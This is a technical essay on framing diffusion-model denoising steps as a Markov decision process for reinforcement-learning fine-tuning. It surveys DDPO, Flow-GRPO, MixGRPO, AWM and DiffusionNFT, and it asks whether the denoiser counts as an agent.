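# Treating diffusion denoising steps as a Markov decision process, and whether that makes the model an agent

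## What are a diffusion model, a Markov decision process and an agent?

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps until a picture remains. A single neural network, called the denoiser, removes the noise at every step. One well-known example is Stable Diffusion, which turns a written prompt into an image, and the same method also produces video and designs for molecules. Reinforcement learning is a different branch of machine learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and learns to favor those that score well. Its best-known successes are in games and robotics, but in recent years researchers have also used it to fine-tune diffusion models, training a finished model further so that its pictures do better on some measure, such as how attractive people find them.

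Treating denoising as a Markov decision process changed how researchers described diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that these models could make high-quality images, and described the network inside them as "a function approximator intended to predict" noise. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, presented a fine-tuning method called DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which treats the same kind of network as a policy and each denoising step as an action. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, also call the denoising process a set of policies and write that each step involves a "decision", in their own quotation marks.

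"Policy", "action" and "decision" are words for agents. But whether we use these terms or the older ones, the network does the same job of taking in a noisy picture and estimating the noise. The newer terms may capture something about the model that the older ones missed, or they may just be notation that lets a training method run. To tell which, we need to know what a diffusion model does at each step, what the formal language of reinforcement learning requires, and what people mean by "agent".

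### From noise to picture

The idea behind diffusion models came from physics. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) proposed slowly destroying the structure in a dataset, then training a model to reverse the process. They did this slowly because learning to undo one small disturbance is far easier than describing everything pictures can look like in a single formula.

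The destructive half, the forward process, involves no neural network at all. Take a training image, x_0. Shrink its pixel values very slightly and add a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to each of them. The result is x_1. Do the same to x_1 to get x_2, and carry on for T steps:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t-1) + √β_t · (fresh noise)

β_t sets how much noise step t adds. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000 and increased β_t from 0.0001 to 0.02, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first step, too little to notice, and about 0.14 in the last. By the end, the original picture is at less than one per cent of its initial strength, and x_1000 is practically pure noise.

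Adding Gaussian noise in many small steps is equivalent to adding a larger amount once, so the training algorithm can compute any x_t directly from x_0. This makes training simple. The algorithm picks a training image and a random step t, mixes in the right amount of noise, and has the network predict that noise. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error and repeats the process with another image and another t. During this training, the network never generates an image from start to finish, and no one scores a finished image.

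In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a "noise detective" who works out what noise was added at each stage. The detective is a metaphor, and "agent" may be one too. They also point out that many different clean pictures could lie behind the same noisy one, so the best prediction is their average, which is a blur when the noise is heavy. Going from noise to picture in one step would produce that blur. Small steps avoid this, and they also keep the mathematics manageable, because the true distribution for a small step backwards is close to a bell curve, while the distribution for a large step may be very different.

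The reverse process is the half that makes pictures. It begins with x_T, an image of pure noise, and works back through x_(T-1), x_(T-2) and so on to x_0; the whole sequence is the denoising chain. In a text-to-image model the network also receives a prompt, c, which stays the same throughout. Black and colleagues write a single step like this:

p(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) = N( μ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² I )

Given the current noisy image and the prompt, the next image is drawn from a bell curve centred at μ with a spread of σ_t. The spread is set in advance for each step and is the same for every pixel. To take a step, the computer calculates μ from the network's prediction, adds fresh noise of size σ_t, and passes the result back to the network as the next input.

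The sampler, the procedure that turns the network's predictions into steps, determines how much fresh noise is added. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that one trained network can be used with a whole family of samplers, without retraining. Each step adds together the current guess at the clean image, a correction that points back toward the current noisy image, and fresh noise multiplied by σ_t. One setting of σ_t gives the sampler that Ho and colleagues used. Setting σ_t to zero removes the fresh noise and makes the sampler deterministic. The deterministic sampler needs far fewer steps, and Song and colleagues reported that it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster.

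With a stochastic sampler, two runs from the same starting noise can produce different images. With a deterministic sampler, the only random step is drawing the starting noise x_T, which then uniquely determines the image (together with the prompt, if there is one), as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) states. Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, normally work this way too. Lai and colleagues describe them as learning a velocity field, which gives a direction and speed for every possible half-finished image and which the sampler follows along a smooth path from noise to image.

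A sampler can use the same weights with a thousand random draws, or with none after the initial noise, depending on a setting outside the network. This is a first, small difficulty with calling the denoising steps actions.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard way to write down a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution of starting states ρ_0, a transition rule P and a reward function R.

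For example, a small robot might move around a three-by-three grid of squares with a charger in the far corner. The state is the square the robot is on, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The robot always begins in the near corner, so the starting distribution gives that square a probability of 1. Under the transition rule, the robot moves as commanded nine times out of ten, and otherwise its wheels slip and it stays put. The reward is −1 for every attempted move and +10 for reaching the charger.

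A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Go right until the wall, then go up" and "pick one of the four directions at random" are both policies. One run from the start to the charger is an episode, and the sum of the rewards along the way is the return. Many textbooks also discount later rewards, so that they count for slightly less than earlier ones. The right-then-up policy needs four successful moves. Without slips, its return would be 10 − 4 = 6. With slips, it needs about 4.4 attempts on average, for an expected return of roughly 5.6. The random policy takes so many moves that its expected return is negative. Reinforcement learning tries to turn policies like the random one into policies like the right-then-up one, using only the rewards.

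"Markov" means that the current state and action are all one needs to predict what comes next, so how the robot got to its square makes no difference. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that one can always meet this condition by defining the state as the entire history so far. The paper is making a point about how general MDPs are. But if nearly anything that unfolds in steps can be described as an MDP, then being able to describe something that way is weak evidence about what kind of thing it is.

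A policy also does not have to be random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) defines both stochastic policies and deterministic ones, which map each state to exactly one action. A denoiser can therefore be called a policy even if its sampler is deterministic, although deterministic sampling causes problems for training methods that rely on trying alternative actions.

Bista treats delayed reward as central. In one of the book's examples, a drone provides network coverage to a crowd. Hovering in place earns a high reward now, but the drone's battery is low, and if it stays it may lose power and fail the mission. Flying off to recharge earns less now but more over the whole episode. A controller that maximized only the next reward would stay. The return, unlike the immediate reward, takes later rewards into account.

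When an episode ends, the next one begins from a newly sampled starting state. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent typically resets its internal state too. The robot carries no memory of yesterday's crossing into today's, unless someone has changed its policy in between.

A contextual bandit has one choice per episode, made after seeing some context and followed at once by a reward. Gazi and colleagues define it as an MDP with a horizon of one step. A robot facing this kind of problem would look at a floor plan, pick one complete route from a list, receive a score and stop. Murphy gives the example of online advertising, where the context is the web page a visitor is reading, the action is which advertisement to show, and the reward is a click. The choice of advertisement doesn't affect which page comes up next. Making an image from a prompt can be treated as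 a contextual bandit if only the finished picture counts as an action, or as an MDP with many steps if each denoising step counts as one.

### What people mean by "agent"

In a Markov decision process, the agent is whatever has the policy. Black and colleagues define it in passing as something that observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward, and acts according to a policy π. The definition requires nothing else, so the robot that picks directions at random is an agent even though it has no goal.

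Specialists differ slightly on what an agent includes. Gazi and colleagues define an agent as a reinforcement learning algorithm that is running, with particular parameters and randomness, in an environment, so the learning procedure is part of the agent. Control engineers avoid the word "agent". Murphy points out that they describe the same setup with a "controller" in place of the agent, a "plant" in place of the environment and costs in place of rewards. The mathematics carries over, so if DDPO had come from a control laboratory, its inventors might have called the denoiser a controller, and fewer readers would have wondered whether it has desires.

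Outside the formalism the word means much more. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they find roughly this idea in biology and philosophy as well as in computer science. To call something an agent in this sense is to make a claim about it, and the claim can be wrong. (Abel and colleagues argue that the answer also depends on choices the observer makes, a complication for later.)

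Technology companies also sell "AI agents", which are usually language models that can use tools. They search the web, run code or fill in forms, and work through a task over many rounds with little supervision. Such a product might use an image generator as one of its tools, but that has no bearing on whether the generator is itself an agent, so we can set the commercial sense aside here.

A denoiser can be an agent in the formal sense, since Black and colleagues put one in the agent's place in the equations and trained it that way. The remaining question is whether this gives any reason to think that the denoiser is an agent in the other sense, one that steers its pictures toward a goal. Textbook language makes the two senses easy to confuse. Murphy, for instance, writes that the goal of the agent is to choose a policy that maximises expected reward, which already sounds like steering.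 But a denoiser does not choose its policy, because the policy is its weights and a training procedure sets them.

People who doubt that the denoiser is an agent in the fuller sense tend to say that it lacks three things. The first is an environment, something outside the policy that responds to each action in a way the policy doesn't already determine, as the slippery floor does. The second is persistence, which means that something of the agent, such as a memory, carries over from one episode to the next. The grid robot lacks this too, since it starts every crossing afresh. The third is consequences, which means that the agent's actions change the situation it faces later.

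## How is denoising turned into a Markov decision process?

Ordinary training teaches a diffusion model to imitate its training data, but people often want something else from it. A chemist who uses one to design drugs wants molecules that work, as Black and colleagues point out in a blog post on DDPO, and not just molecules that look plausible. DDPO needs only a function r(x_0, c) that gives a number to a finished image x_0 made for a prompt c. The aim is to adjust the network's weights, written θ, so that this number goes up on average:

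J(θ) = the average of r(x_0, c), over the prompts c and the images x_0 that the model makes for them

There are no steps, actions or decisions in J. They come in through the method that Black and colleagues chose for raising it.

### The mapping

In DDPO, making one image is one episode. The table compares each part of DDPO's decision process with its counterpart for the grid robot.

| Part of the MDP | Grid robot | DDPO |
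|---|---|---|
| State | The square the robot is on | The prompt c, the step number t and the noisy image x_t |
| Action | Up, down, left or right | The next, slightly cleaner image, x_(t-1) |
| Policy | The probability of each direction on each square | The bell curve for one denoising step, p(x_(t-1) given x_t and c) |
| Transition | The robot moves as commanded nine times in ten | The action becomes the new noisy image, t drops by one and c stays the same |
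| Reward | −1 per attempted move, +10 at the charger | r(x_0, c) when the finished image appears, 0 before that |
| Start | The near corner | A random prompt, t = T and an image of pure noise |

The state has to include the step number for the process to be Markov, because the right next step depends on how much noise should be left.

Each action is an entire compressed image, which in Stable Diffusion consists of 16,384 numbers, whereas the robot only picks one of four directions. A separate decoder expands the image once denoising is finished.

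The policy is the neural network and the sampler together, because the probability of an action depends on both the network's μ and the sampler's spread σ_t.

The transition rule only copies the action into the next state and lowers the counter. This makes the transition deterministic, unlike the robot's, where the wheels can slip. Fan and Lee (2023) had used the same construction a few months earlier in *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*, where they describe the action as choosing the next state.

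As for the reward, all the actions before the last one earn nothing, and the last one earns the score of the finished image. (Readers who check the original formula will find the reward at t = 0, when there is no action left to take. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, repeat it in that form. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, present a very similar method and number the steps upward, which puts the reward on the last action, where it belongs. All three mean the same thing.)

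### Why divide the image into steps?

Policy gradient methods make well-rewarded actions more likely, which requires computing how likely each action was. If the action is the whole finished image, this means computing p(x_0 | c), the probability density of that image given the prompt.

No one can calculate this exactly for a model like Stable Diffusion. The same image could have come from many different starting noises by many different routes, and the density adds up all of them:

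p(x_0 | c) = ∫ p(x_T) · p(x_(T-1) | x_T, c) · ... · p(x_0 | x_1, c) dx_1 ... dx_T

With 50 steps, this is an integral over 50 × 16,384 = 819,200 variables, and its integrand includes a large neural network. Fan and colleagues note that the integral has no known closed form.

A single step is much easier, because it is a bell curve with a known centre and spread:

log p(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) = −‖x_(t-1) − μ(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + a constant

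The computer already calculates μ while making the image, so it can get the exact log-likelihood of the step just by measuring how far x_(t-1) landed from μ. This is the main reason for the many-step formulation. Black and colleagues describe the likelihood of each step as exact and extremely easy to compute, in contrast to the approximate likelihood of the final sample.

One could also avoid likelihoods by differentiating the reward back through all the denoising steps. Fan and colleagues considered this for Stable Diffusion but decided against it because it uses a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. It also requires a reward with a useful derivative. Policy gradients require only the reward's value, so the reward can be something like file size.

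### From scores to gradients

The gradient of J, written ∇J, gives the direction in which to move the weights. One run of the model produces a path x_T, ..., x_0, and the probability of the whole path is a product:

p_θ(path) = p(x_T) · p_θ(x_(T-1) | x_T, c) · ... · p_θ(x_0 | x_1, c)

J is the average reward over paths, which is the integral of p_θ(path) · r(x_0, c). Only the probability depends on θ. By the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇p = p · ∇log p, so the derivative is again an average over paths:

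∇J = E[ r(x_0, c) · ∇log p_θ(path) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise does not depend on θ, so its term disappears, and what remains is

∇J = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) ]

Fan and colleagues prove this under continuity conditions that let them swap the derivative and the integral. To estimate the gradient, one generates a batch of images, scores them, multiplies each score by the summed gradients for that image's steps, and averages the results. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE. Black and colleagues call the version of their method that uses it DDPO-SF.

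The update weights every step in a run by the same final score. If an image scores well, the update makes all 50 of its steps more likely, including any that made the image worse. The method can separate helpful steps from harmful ones only by averaging over many images.

The proof applies calculus to a product of bell curves and doesn't use the MDP. Fan and Lee prove their version of the result first and then construct an MDP to explain why it "could be viewed as policy gradient".

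For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-likelihood is (x_(t-1) − μ)/σ_t² times the derivative of μ, and x_(t-1) − μ is the fresh noise that the sampler added. When an image scores well, the update shifts μ at each step in the direction of the noise added there. The part of the "action" that training learns from therefore comes from a random number generator. Robots with continuous controls can learn in the same way. If σ_t is zero, there is no noise to learn from and the formula divides by zero.

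People nevertheless often run the fine-tuned model with a deterministic sampler, whose steps involve no random choice. Sheng and colleagues found that this preserved most of the improvement when they used DDPO to fine-tune a model on ImageReward, a scoring network trained on human judgments of images. The average score rose from 0.32 to 0.92 with noise in the sampler, and to 0.84 without it.

### Reusing images

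The gradient formula holds only for images made with the current weights. After one update the batch is out of date, and every new image costs another 50 denoising steps. The stronger version of DDPO, called DDPO-IS, gets several updates out of each batch through importance sampling, which weights each step by a ratio:

p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) / p_old(x_(t-1) | x_t, c)

Here p_old is the model that generated the images. If the new weights make a step twice as likely as the old ones, that step gets twice the weight. A full correction would multiply the ratios for every step in the path, but that product has very high variance, so DDPO uses each step's own ratio instead. This approximation is good only while the old and new models are close.

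Clipping keeps the updated model close to the one that generated the samples. It comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and it limits the ratio of a step's probability under the updated model to its probability under the earlier one. A well-scoring step stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above 1 + ε, and a badly scoring step stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. Black and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both set ε to 0.0001, while 0.2 is common in other applications of PPO.

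"Well-scoring" has to mean scoring better than expected, or a scorer that gave only positive numbers would make every step look good. In some of their experiments, Fan and colleagues use a second network to estimate, from a half-finished image, the reward it will eventually get. They subtract this estimate from the actual reward, which makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", the ImageReward score after training was 1.51 with this subtraction and 0.86 without it.

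The forecast of how a half-finished picture will turn out is used only in training, where it affects the size of the weight updates. One might expect an agent to have such a forecast, but the model generates images without it.

### One decision or fifty?

Black and colleagues also describe the model as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the state, the finished image as the only action, and the same objective J.

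This one-step version corresponds to reward-weighted regression (RWR). The model generates a batch of images, a reward function scores them, and ordinary denoising training then runs on those images, giving more weight to the ones with higher scores. An image's weight is either the exponential of its scaled reward, or one if the reward is above a threshold and zero otherwise.

Black and colleagues give two reasons why RWR maximizes J only approximately. Weighting the training data this way is an approximation even when the likelihood is exact, and the denoising loss does not give an exact likelihood because it comes from a bound on the likelihood of an image.

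So we have one description in which the model makes a single decision per image, and another in which it makes fifty. A toy example shows how they are related. Suppose that an "image" is a single number and that there are only two denoising steps:

x_2 ~ N(0, 1)

x_1 ~ N(x_2/2 + θ, 1)

x_0 ~ N(x_1/2 + θ, 1)

The reward is x_0 itself. On average, x_1 is θ and x_0 is θ/2 + θ = 1.5θ. The expected reward is therefore 1.5θ, and the correct gradient with respect to θ is 1.5.

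The two steps, each of which is one action, add fresh noise e_1 and e_0. Because the spread is 1, the gradient of each step's log-likelihood is its noise, and the policy gradient is the average of x_0 · (e_1 + e_0). The final number x_0 contains all of e_0 but only half of e_1, since the last step halves its input. The first action therefore contributes 1/2 and the second contributes 1, for a total of 1.5.

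The estimate averages 1.5 over many runs, but any single run can be far off. For example, if θ = 0, x_2 = 0.4, and the noise is 0.6 and then −0.1, then x_1 = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and x_0 = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the estimate is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

With one action, we ignore x_1 and use only the distribution of x_0, which is normal with mean 1.5θ and variance 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 1.3125. The gradient of its log-likelihood is 1.5 · (x_0 − 1.5θ)/1.3125. Multiplying by x_0 and averaging gives 1.5 × 1.3125/1.3125, which is 1.5 again.

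The two descriptions have the same objective and give the same direction for updating θ. The one-action estimate is slightly less noisy (at θ = 0 its variance is 4.5, compared with 4.875) because it leaves out some of the randomness in the intermediate steps. But it requires the distribution of x_0, which took one line to work out here and would take an integral over 819,200 variables for Stable Diffusion. If someone found an efficient way to compute that integral, there would be much less reason to describe denoising as fifty actions.

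Fan and colleagues add a KL penalty, a term that grows as the fine-tuned model's distribution departs from the original model's. They wanted it to measure the change in the distribution of finished images, but they couldn't calculate that. Instead they use the sum of the changes at each denoising step, which they prove is always at least as large.

In the toy example, let the original model have θ = 0. The penalty on finished images is then about 0.857θ², and the penalty on steps is θ². If training maximizes the reward minus the penalty, it ends at θ = 0.875 with the image penalty and θ = 0.75 with the step penalty. Treating the steps as actions can therefore change the trained model, at least when people use the step penalty in place of the image penalty they wanted.

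### Trying it on Stable Diffusion

Black and colleagues tested both approaches on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 50 steps per image, so each episode had 50 actions and one reward. Their main comparison used three reward functions. One favored images that make small JPEG files, another favored images that make large ones, and the third was the score from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that estimates how attractive people will find a picture. Each prompt just named an animal. For the aesthetic reward, the animals came from a list of 45 common ones.

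File size is a good test objective because it is easy to measure and the score is unambiguous.

They ran both versions of DDPO against both versions of RWR. DDPO did better on all three rewards, and DDPO-IS did best of all. (Black and colleagues later learned that there was a mistake in their aesthetic scorer. The scores may not be comparable with other people's, but every method in the comparison had to please the same faulty scorer.)

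DDPO, which treats denoising as a series of decisions, did better than RWR, which doesn't. This may be partly because DDPO trained on fresher data, so the result isn't clear evidence that denoising really is a series of decisions. DDPO made 256 images per round before updating the model, while RWR made 10,000, so RWR did much of its training on images from an out-of-date version of the model.

Black and colleagues raise this problem and tested how much it matters by splitting RWR's sampling into smaller, more frequent rounds. Results improved up to a point and then worsened, and RWR didn't match DDPO at any setting, so stale data can't explain the whole gap. The most likely explanation for the rest is that DDPO uses exact likelihoods, while RWR approximates them. But a more accurate gradient should improve results whether or not the network is deciding anything.

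Fan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using prompts such as "A green colored rabbit". Reinforcement learning and reward-weighted supervised training each used 20,000 images and a KL penalty. Eight human raters preferred the reinforcement learning results for image quality and for how well they matched the prompt. Here too, only reinforcement learning trained on new images, since all the supervised images came from the original model. Fan and colleagues attribute the higher reward scores to this difference.

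Given the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to produce pictures of whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After fine-tuning, it produced flowers, and its ImageReward score increased from −0.52 to 1.12.

### Where the idea came from

Bachman and Precup proposed treating data generation as a decision process in 2015, the same year that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models. In *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making*, they described generative models as policies that set one group of variables after another, and they applied this view directly to Sohl-Dickstein's model. In their account, the process that destroys training images provides example paths, and the network learns to follow these paths in reverse, much as a robot might learn from demonstrations.

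They used this view to improve an existing image model. Partly by making each "action" depend on the current state, as in a typical policy, they lowered the model's score on a test with handwritten digits from 87.4 to 85.5 (lower is better).

A footnote extends the argument to "all generative models implemented and executed on an actual computer". If every generative model can be described as a policy, then describing a diffusion model as one doesn't show that it has a special kind of agency.

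Fan and Lee were, to their knowledge, the first to train diffusion models with reinforcement learning. They wanted to speed up sampling by using 10 steps instead of 1,000. Their reward came from a critic, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones and keeps changing as the generator improves. Their model therefore had a policy, actions and a reward, but its task was still to match the training data. They also derived the gradient without an MDP, by differentiating through all the steps, and noted that the two versions agree on average. They preferred the policy gradient for practical reasons such as memory use and numerical stability.

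DDPO and DPOK followed in May 2023. Ying Fan was also the first author of DPOK, and her team worked independently of Black's. Both teams replaced the critic with rewards for qualities people might want in an image, and Black's team explicitly allowed any reward function.

Some later methods alter the mapping or do without it, but it is still standard. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a 2026 survey by Ma, Wei and colleagues, defines the mapping in much the same way, with deterministic transitions and a reward only at the final step. The survey uses more ambitious language than earlier work, though, calling the denoising steps a "thinking" trajectory and saying that reinforcement learning moves generation toward planning, reflection and self-correction. These claims about what trained models do would need support from experiments on those models. The mapping can't support them,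 because it is essentially the one that Fan and Lee used to make a model match its training data in fewer steps.

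## Do the steps have to be treated as actions?

DDPO treats an image as 50 actions because the likelihood of a single denoising step is easy to calculate, unlike that of a whole image. Since 2025, other teams have trained the same kind of model on the same kind of reward while counting ten, four, or one action per image. One method doesn't use action probabilities. Most of these teams ran experiments on the same flow model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so we can compare the effects of changing the count fairly directly.

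### Adding noise to create a policy

A flow model's usual sampler is deterministic, but policy gradients need steps that are sampled at random. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds noise to the sampler during training.

In a flow model, time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image), and the network predicts a velocity v. The deterministic sampler follows dx = v dt. Flow-GRPO replaces this with

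dx = [ v + (σ_t² / 2t) · (x + (1 − t)v) ] dt + σ_t dw

where dw is fresh noise and σ_t sets its size. On its own, the fresh noise would spread the half-finished images out too widely. The extra term in the brackets pulls them back toward values that are common at that stage, by just enough to cancel the spreading.

The same trick works on a large collection of plain numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If we multiply each number by 0.9 and add fresh Gaussian noise with variance 0.19, every number changes, but the variance of the collection is still 0.81 + 0.19 = 1.

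In Flow-GRPO, likewise, two runs from the same starting noise now take different paths, but the distribution of half-finished images at each moment (the marginal distribution) stays the same, apart from small errors from taking steps of finite size. Each step is now drawn from a bell curve with a known centre and spread, so the DDPO formulas apply. Liu and colleagues made the policy stochastic by changing the sampler and left the network as it was.

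GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a method from language-model training. For each prompt, the model makes a group of images. An image's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This calculation replaces the second network that DPOK used to estimate rewards in advance. The updates then work much as in DDPO, with clipped probability ratios for each step.

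With too little added noise, the images in a group were so alike that the reward improved slowly. More noise sped up training up to a point, after which it brought no further benefit. Far too much noise ruined the images, so they all scored zero and the model learned nothing.

Liu and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on images made in 10 steps instead of the usual 40. These images were rougher, but still good enough to show which ones deserved a higher score. Training ran more than four times faster and reached the same final reward. Using five steps didn't reliably save any more time. After training, they went back to 40 steps.

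Their main test was GenEval, which uses prompts like "a photo of four giraffes" and an object detector to check the number, color and position of the objects. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. A model trained instead to write requested text inside an image improved from 59% to 92% on that task.

### Making only some of the steps random

Flow-GRPO adds noise at every denoising step during training, while *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds it at only a few. In MixGRPO's standard setup, the model makes an image in 25 steps, of which four consecutive steps are random and the rest are deterministic. Training computes probabilities and updates for the four random steps. The random steps start at the noisiest end of the chain and move one step later after every 25 training iterations.

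Li and colleagues trained on fewer steps partly because it takes less compute. They also argue that early steps mostly determine an image's overall structure and late steps its details, so training on all the steps at once can pull the weights in conflicting directions.

Li and colleagues compared MixGRPO with DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO that adds noise at all 25 steps and trains on a random 14 of them. Both started from FLUX.1-dev, another flow model, whose ImageReward score was 1.09. DanceGRPO raised the score to 1.44, while MixGRPO raised it to 1.65 and took about half as long per iteration. When DanceGRPO was limited to training on four steps, as MixGRPO is, it reached only 1.34, so the number of actions isn't the only thing that affects the score.

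They also tried other window sizes. A window of one step, which means one action per image, scored 1.63 on ImageReward, the same as a window of four in that experiment. A window of six scored 1.55. But on UnifiedReward, another automatic measure of image quality, the one-step version scored 3.24, below the untrained model's 3.37, while the four-step version scored 3.42.

The toy model from the DDPO discussion shows why a moving window can work. It has two steps, x_1 = x_2/2 + θ + e_1 and x_0 = x_1/2 + θ + e_0, where e_1 and e_0 are fresh noise. The reward is x_0, and the correct gradient is 1.5. If only the last step is random, the policy gradient averages 1, because it misses the effect that θ has through the first step. If only the first step is random, it averages 0.5. Moving the window over each step in turn gives a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the same as treating both steps as actions at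 once.

The network's steps inside the window are actions. Its steps after the window affect what an action leads to before the reward arrives, much like the slipping wheels of the grid robot. The same network, with the same weights, is therefore the policy at some steps and part of the environment at others. Moving the window changes these roles, but at each step the network still predicts a velocity from a noisy image.

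### One action per image

In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) treat the entire sampling process as one action. They wanted to fix a weakness in methods like Flow-GRPO, which reinforce all the noise that went into a good image, including noise that made it worse. They roughly estimate that close to half of the individual updates may work against the reward.

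Their method generates images in pairs. Both images start from the same noise, and the sampler adds a small amount of fresh noise along the way, so they come out with a similar layout but different details. A reward function scores them both. The method then computes

(reward of second − reward of first) × (second image − first image)

This product always points toward the better image. Suppose the second image has a brighter sky and a lower score. The difference between the images points toward a brighter sky, but the difference in reward is negative, so the product points toward a darker sky. Training then shifts the velocity in this direction at every step of both runs. The method also rescales the difference between the images so that pairs with large differences don't dominate. It takes its name from the finite difference, an estimate of a slope from two nearby points.

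The network still runs 40 times per image, and training still adjusts its output at all 40 points. But training uses the same direction for every point in a run and takes it from the finished images, whereas Flow-GRPO uses the random noise added at each point. This assumes that changing a half-finished image will change the finished one in a similar way. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct counterexamples, but they argue that the assumption holds well enough in practice because later steps tend to fill in detail around what is already there.

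They compared the paired method with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward combined scores from PickScore, a network trained on human preferences between images, and from a vision-language model that checked whether the image matched its prompt. The paired method reached a given reward 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO with 40 training steps, and 5 times faster than Flow-GRPO with 10. On a separate test of how well images match their prompts, the paired method's best score was 84.3, against 79.6 for Flow-GRPO.

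The change in the number of actions explains only part of the gap, because McAllister and colleagues also changed how the sampler adds noise. They tested the new sampler separately, with each step still treated as an action, and Flow-GRPO's best score on the prompt test rose from 79.6 to 82.9, which is most of the gap. Early in training, the two changes contributed more equally. After 200 rounds, the original Flow-GRPO scored 71.1 and the version with the new sampler scored 76.7. Also replacing the step-by-step updates with paired ones raised the score to 82.1.

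*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also uses one action per image but stays closer to ordinary training. The state is the prompt, and the action is the finished image. The model generates a group of images for a prompt, and each image gets an advantage as in Flow-GRPO. Ordinary denoising training then runs on these images, with each image's loss multiplied by its advantage. This trains the network to reproduce images that scored above average and to move away from those that scored below.

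On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this method (AWM) matched Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 about 16.5 times faster in computing time. With further training, it reached 0.985.

Xue and colleagues also proved that a DDPO update resembles ordinary denoising training. In ordinary training, the network learns from pairs of a noisy image and the clean image behind it, which serves as the target. A DDPO update uses the next, slightly less noisy image as the target instead. Given the current noisy image, both kinds of target have the same average. At any given step, the average DDPO update therefore equals the average update from advantage-weighted denoising training, multiplied by a positive factor that depends on the step.

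The less noisy image is a worse target because it still contains noise. By the paper's formula, this adds a variance of 3.2 for each number in the image halfway through a chain of ten equal steps. The clean target's variance at that point is at most 4 on average, so using the next step as the target adds a lot of noise. Xue and colleagues checked this by training ordinary image models with no reward, and the ones with noisy targets learned more slowly.

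The proof covers only averages over unlimited samples and a single update from the current weights, and it does not account for the errors from taking steps of finite size. Within those limits, treating each step as an action teaches the network the same thing, on average, as denoising training that favors well-scored images.

### Training without action probabilities

DDPO, Flow-GRPO and AWM need the likelihood of an action, or an estimate of it. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs only the finished images and their rewards.

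First, the model makes a group of images for each prompt, with any sampler. The method converts each reward to a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average for that prompt. It then discards the path that led to the image and works on the forward process, the half of diffusion that destroys images. It mixes a finished image with a random amount of noise and calculates the correct velocity v, just as in the original training. The loss is

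r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

In the simplest setting, v⁺ is the prediction of the network being trained, and v⁻ is v⁺ reflected around the prediction of an older copy of the network. If v⁺ is higher than the older copy's prediction, v⁻ is lower than that prediction by the same amount.

For example, suppose the old network predicts 0 for some pixel and the correct velocity is 1. If the image got the top score, r is 1 and the loss is lowest when the new network predicts 1. If the image got the bottom score, r is 0 and the loss is lowest at −1, so the network learns to move away from this image. An average image leaves the prediction at 0, and an image with r = 0.75 moves it to 0.5.

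This is supervised learning, in which a network learns to match given targets, but here a reward determines how far the network moves toward or away from each one. One could still call the finished image an action, but the method never calculates its probability.

On GenEval, DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The low starting score exaggerates the improvement, because Zheng and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. With guidance on, the same model starts at 0.63. DiffusionNFT still finished with a higher score, and across four tasks it was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

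Zheng and colleagues also tested which samplers made the best training images. Deterministic samplers did better than noisy ones, especially when the reward was PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. Flow-GRPO has to add noise to have actions. In a method that doesn't need actions, the noise only makes the training images worse.

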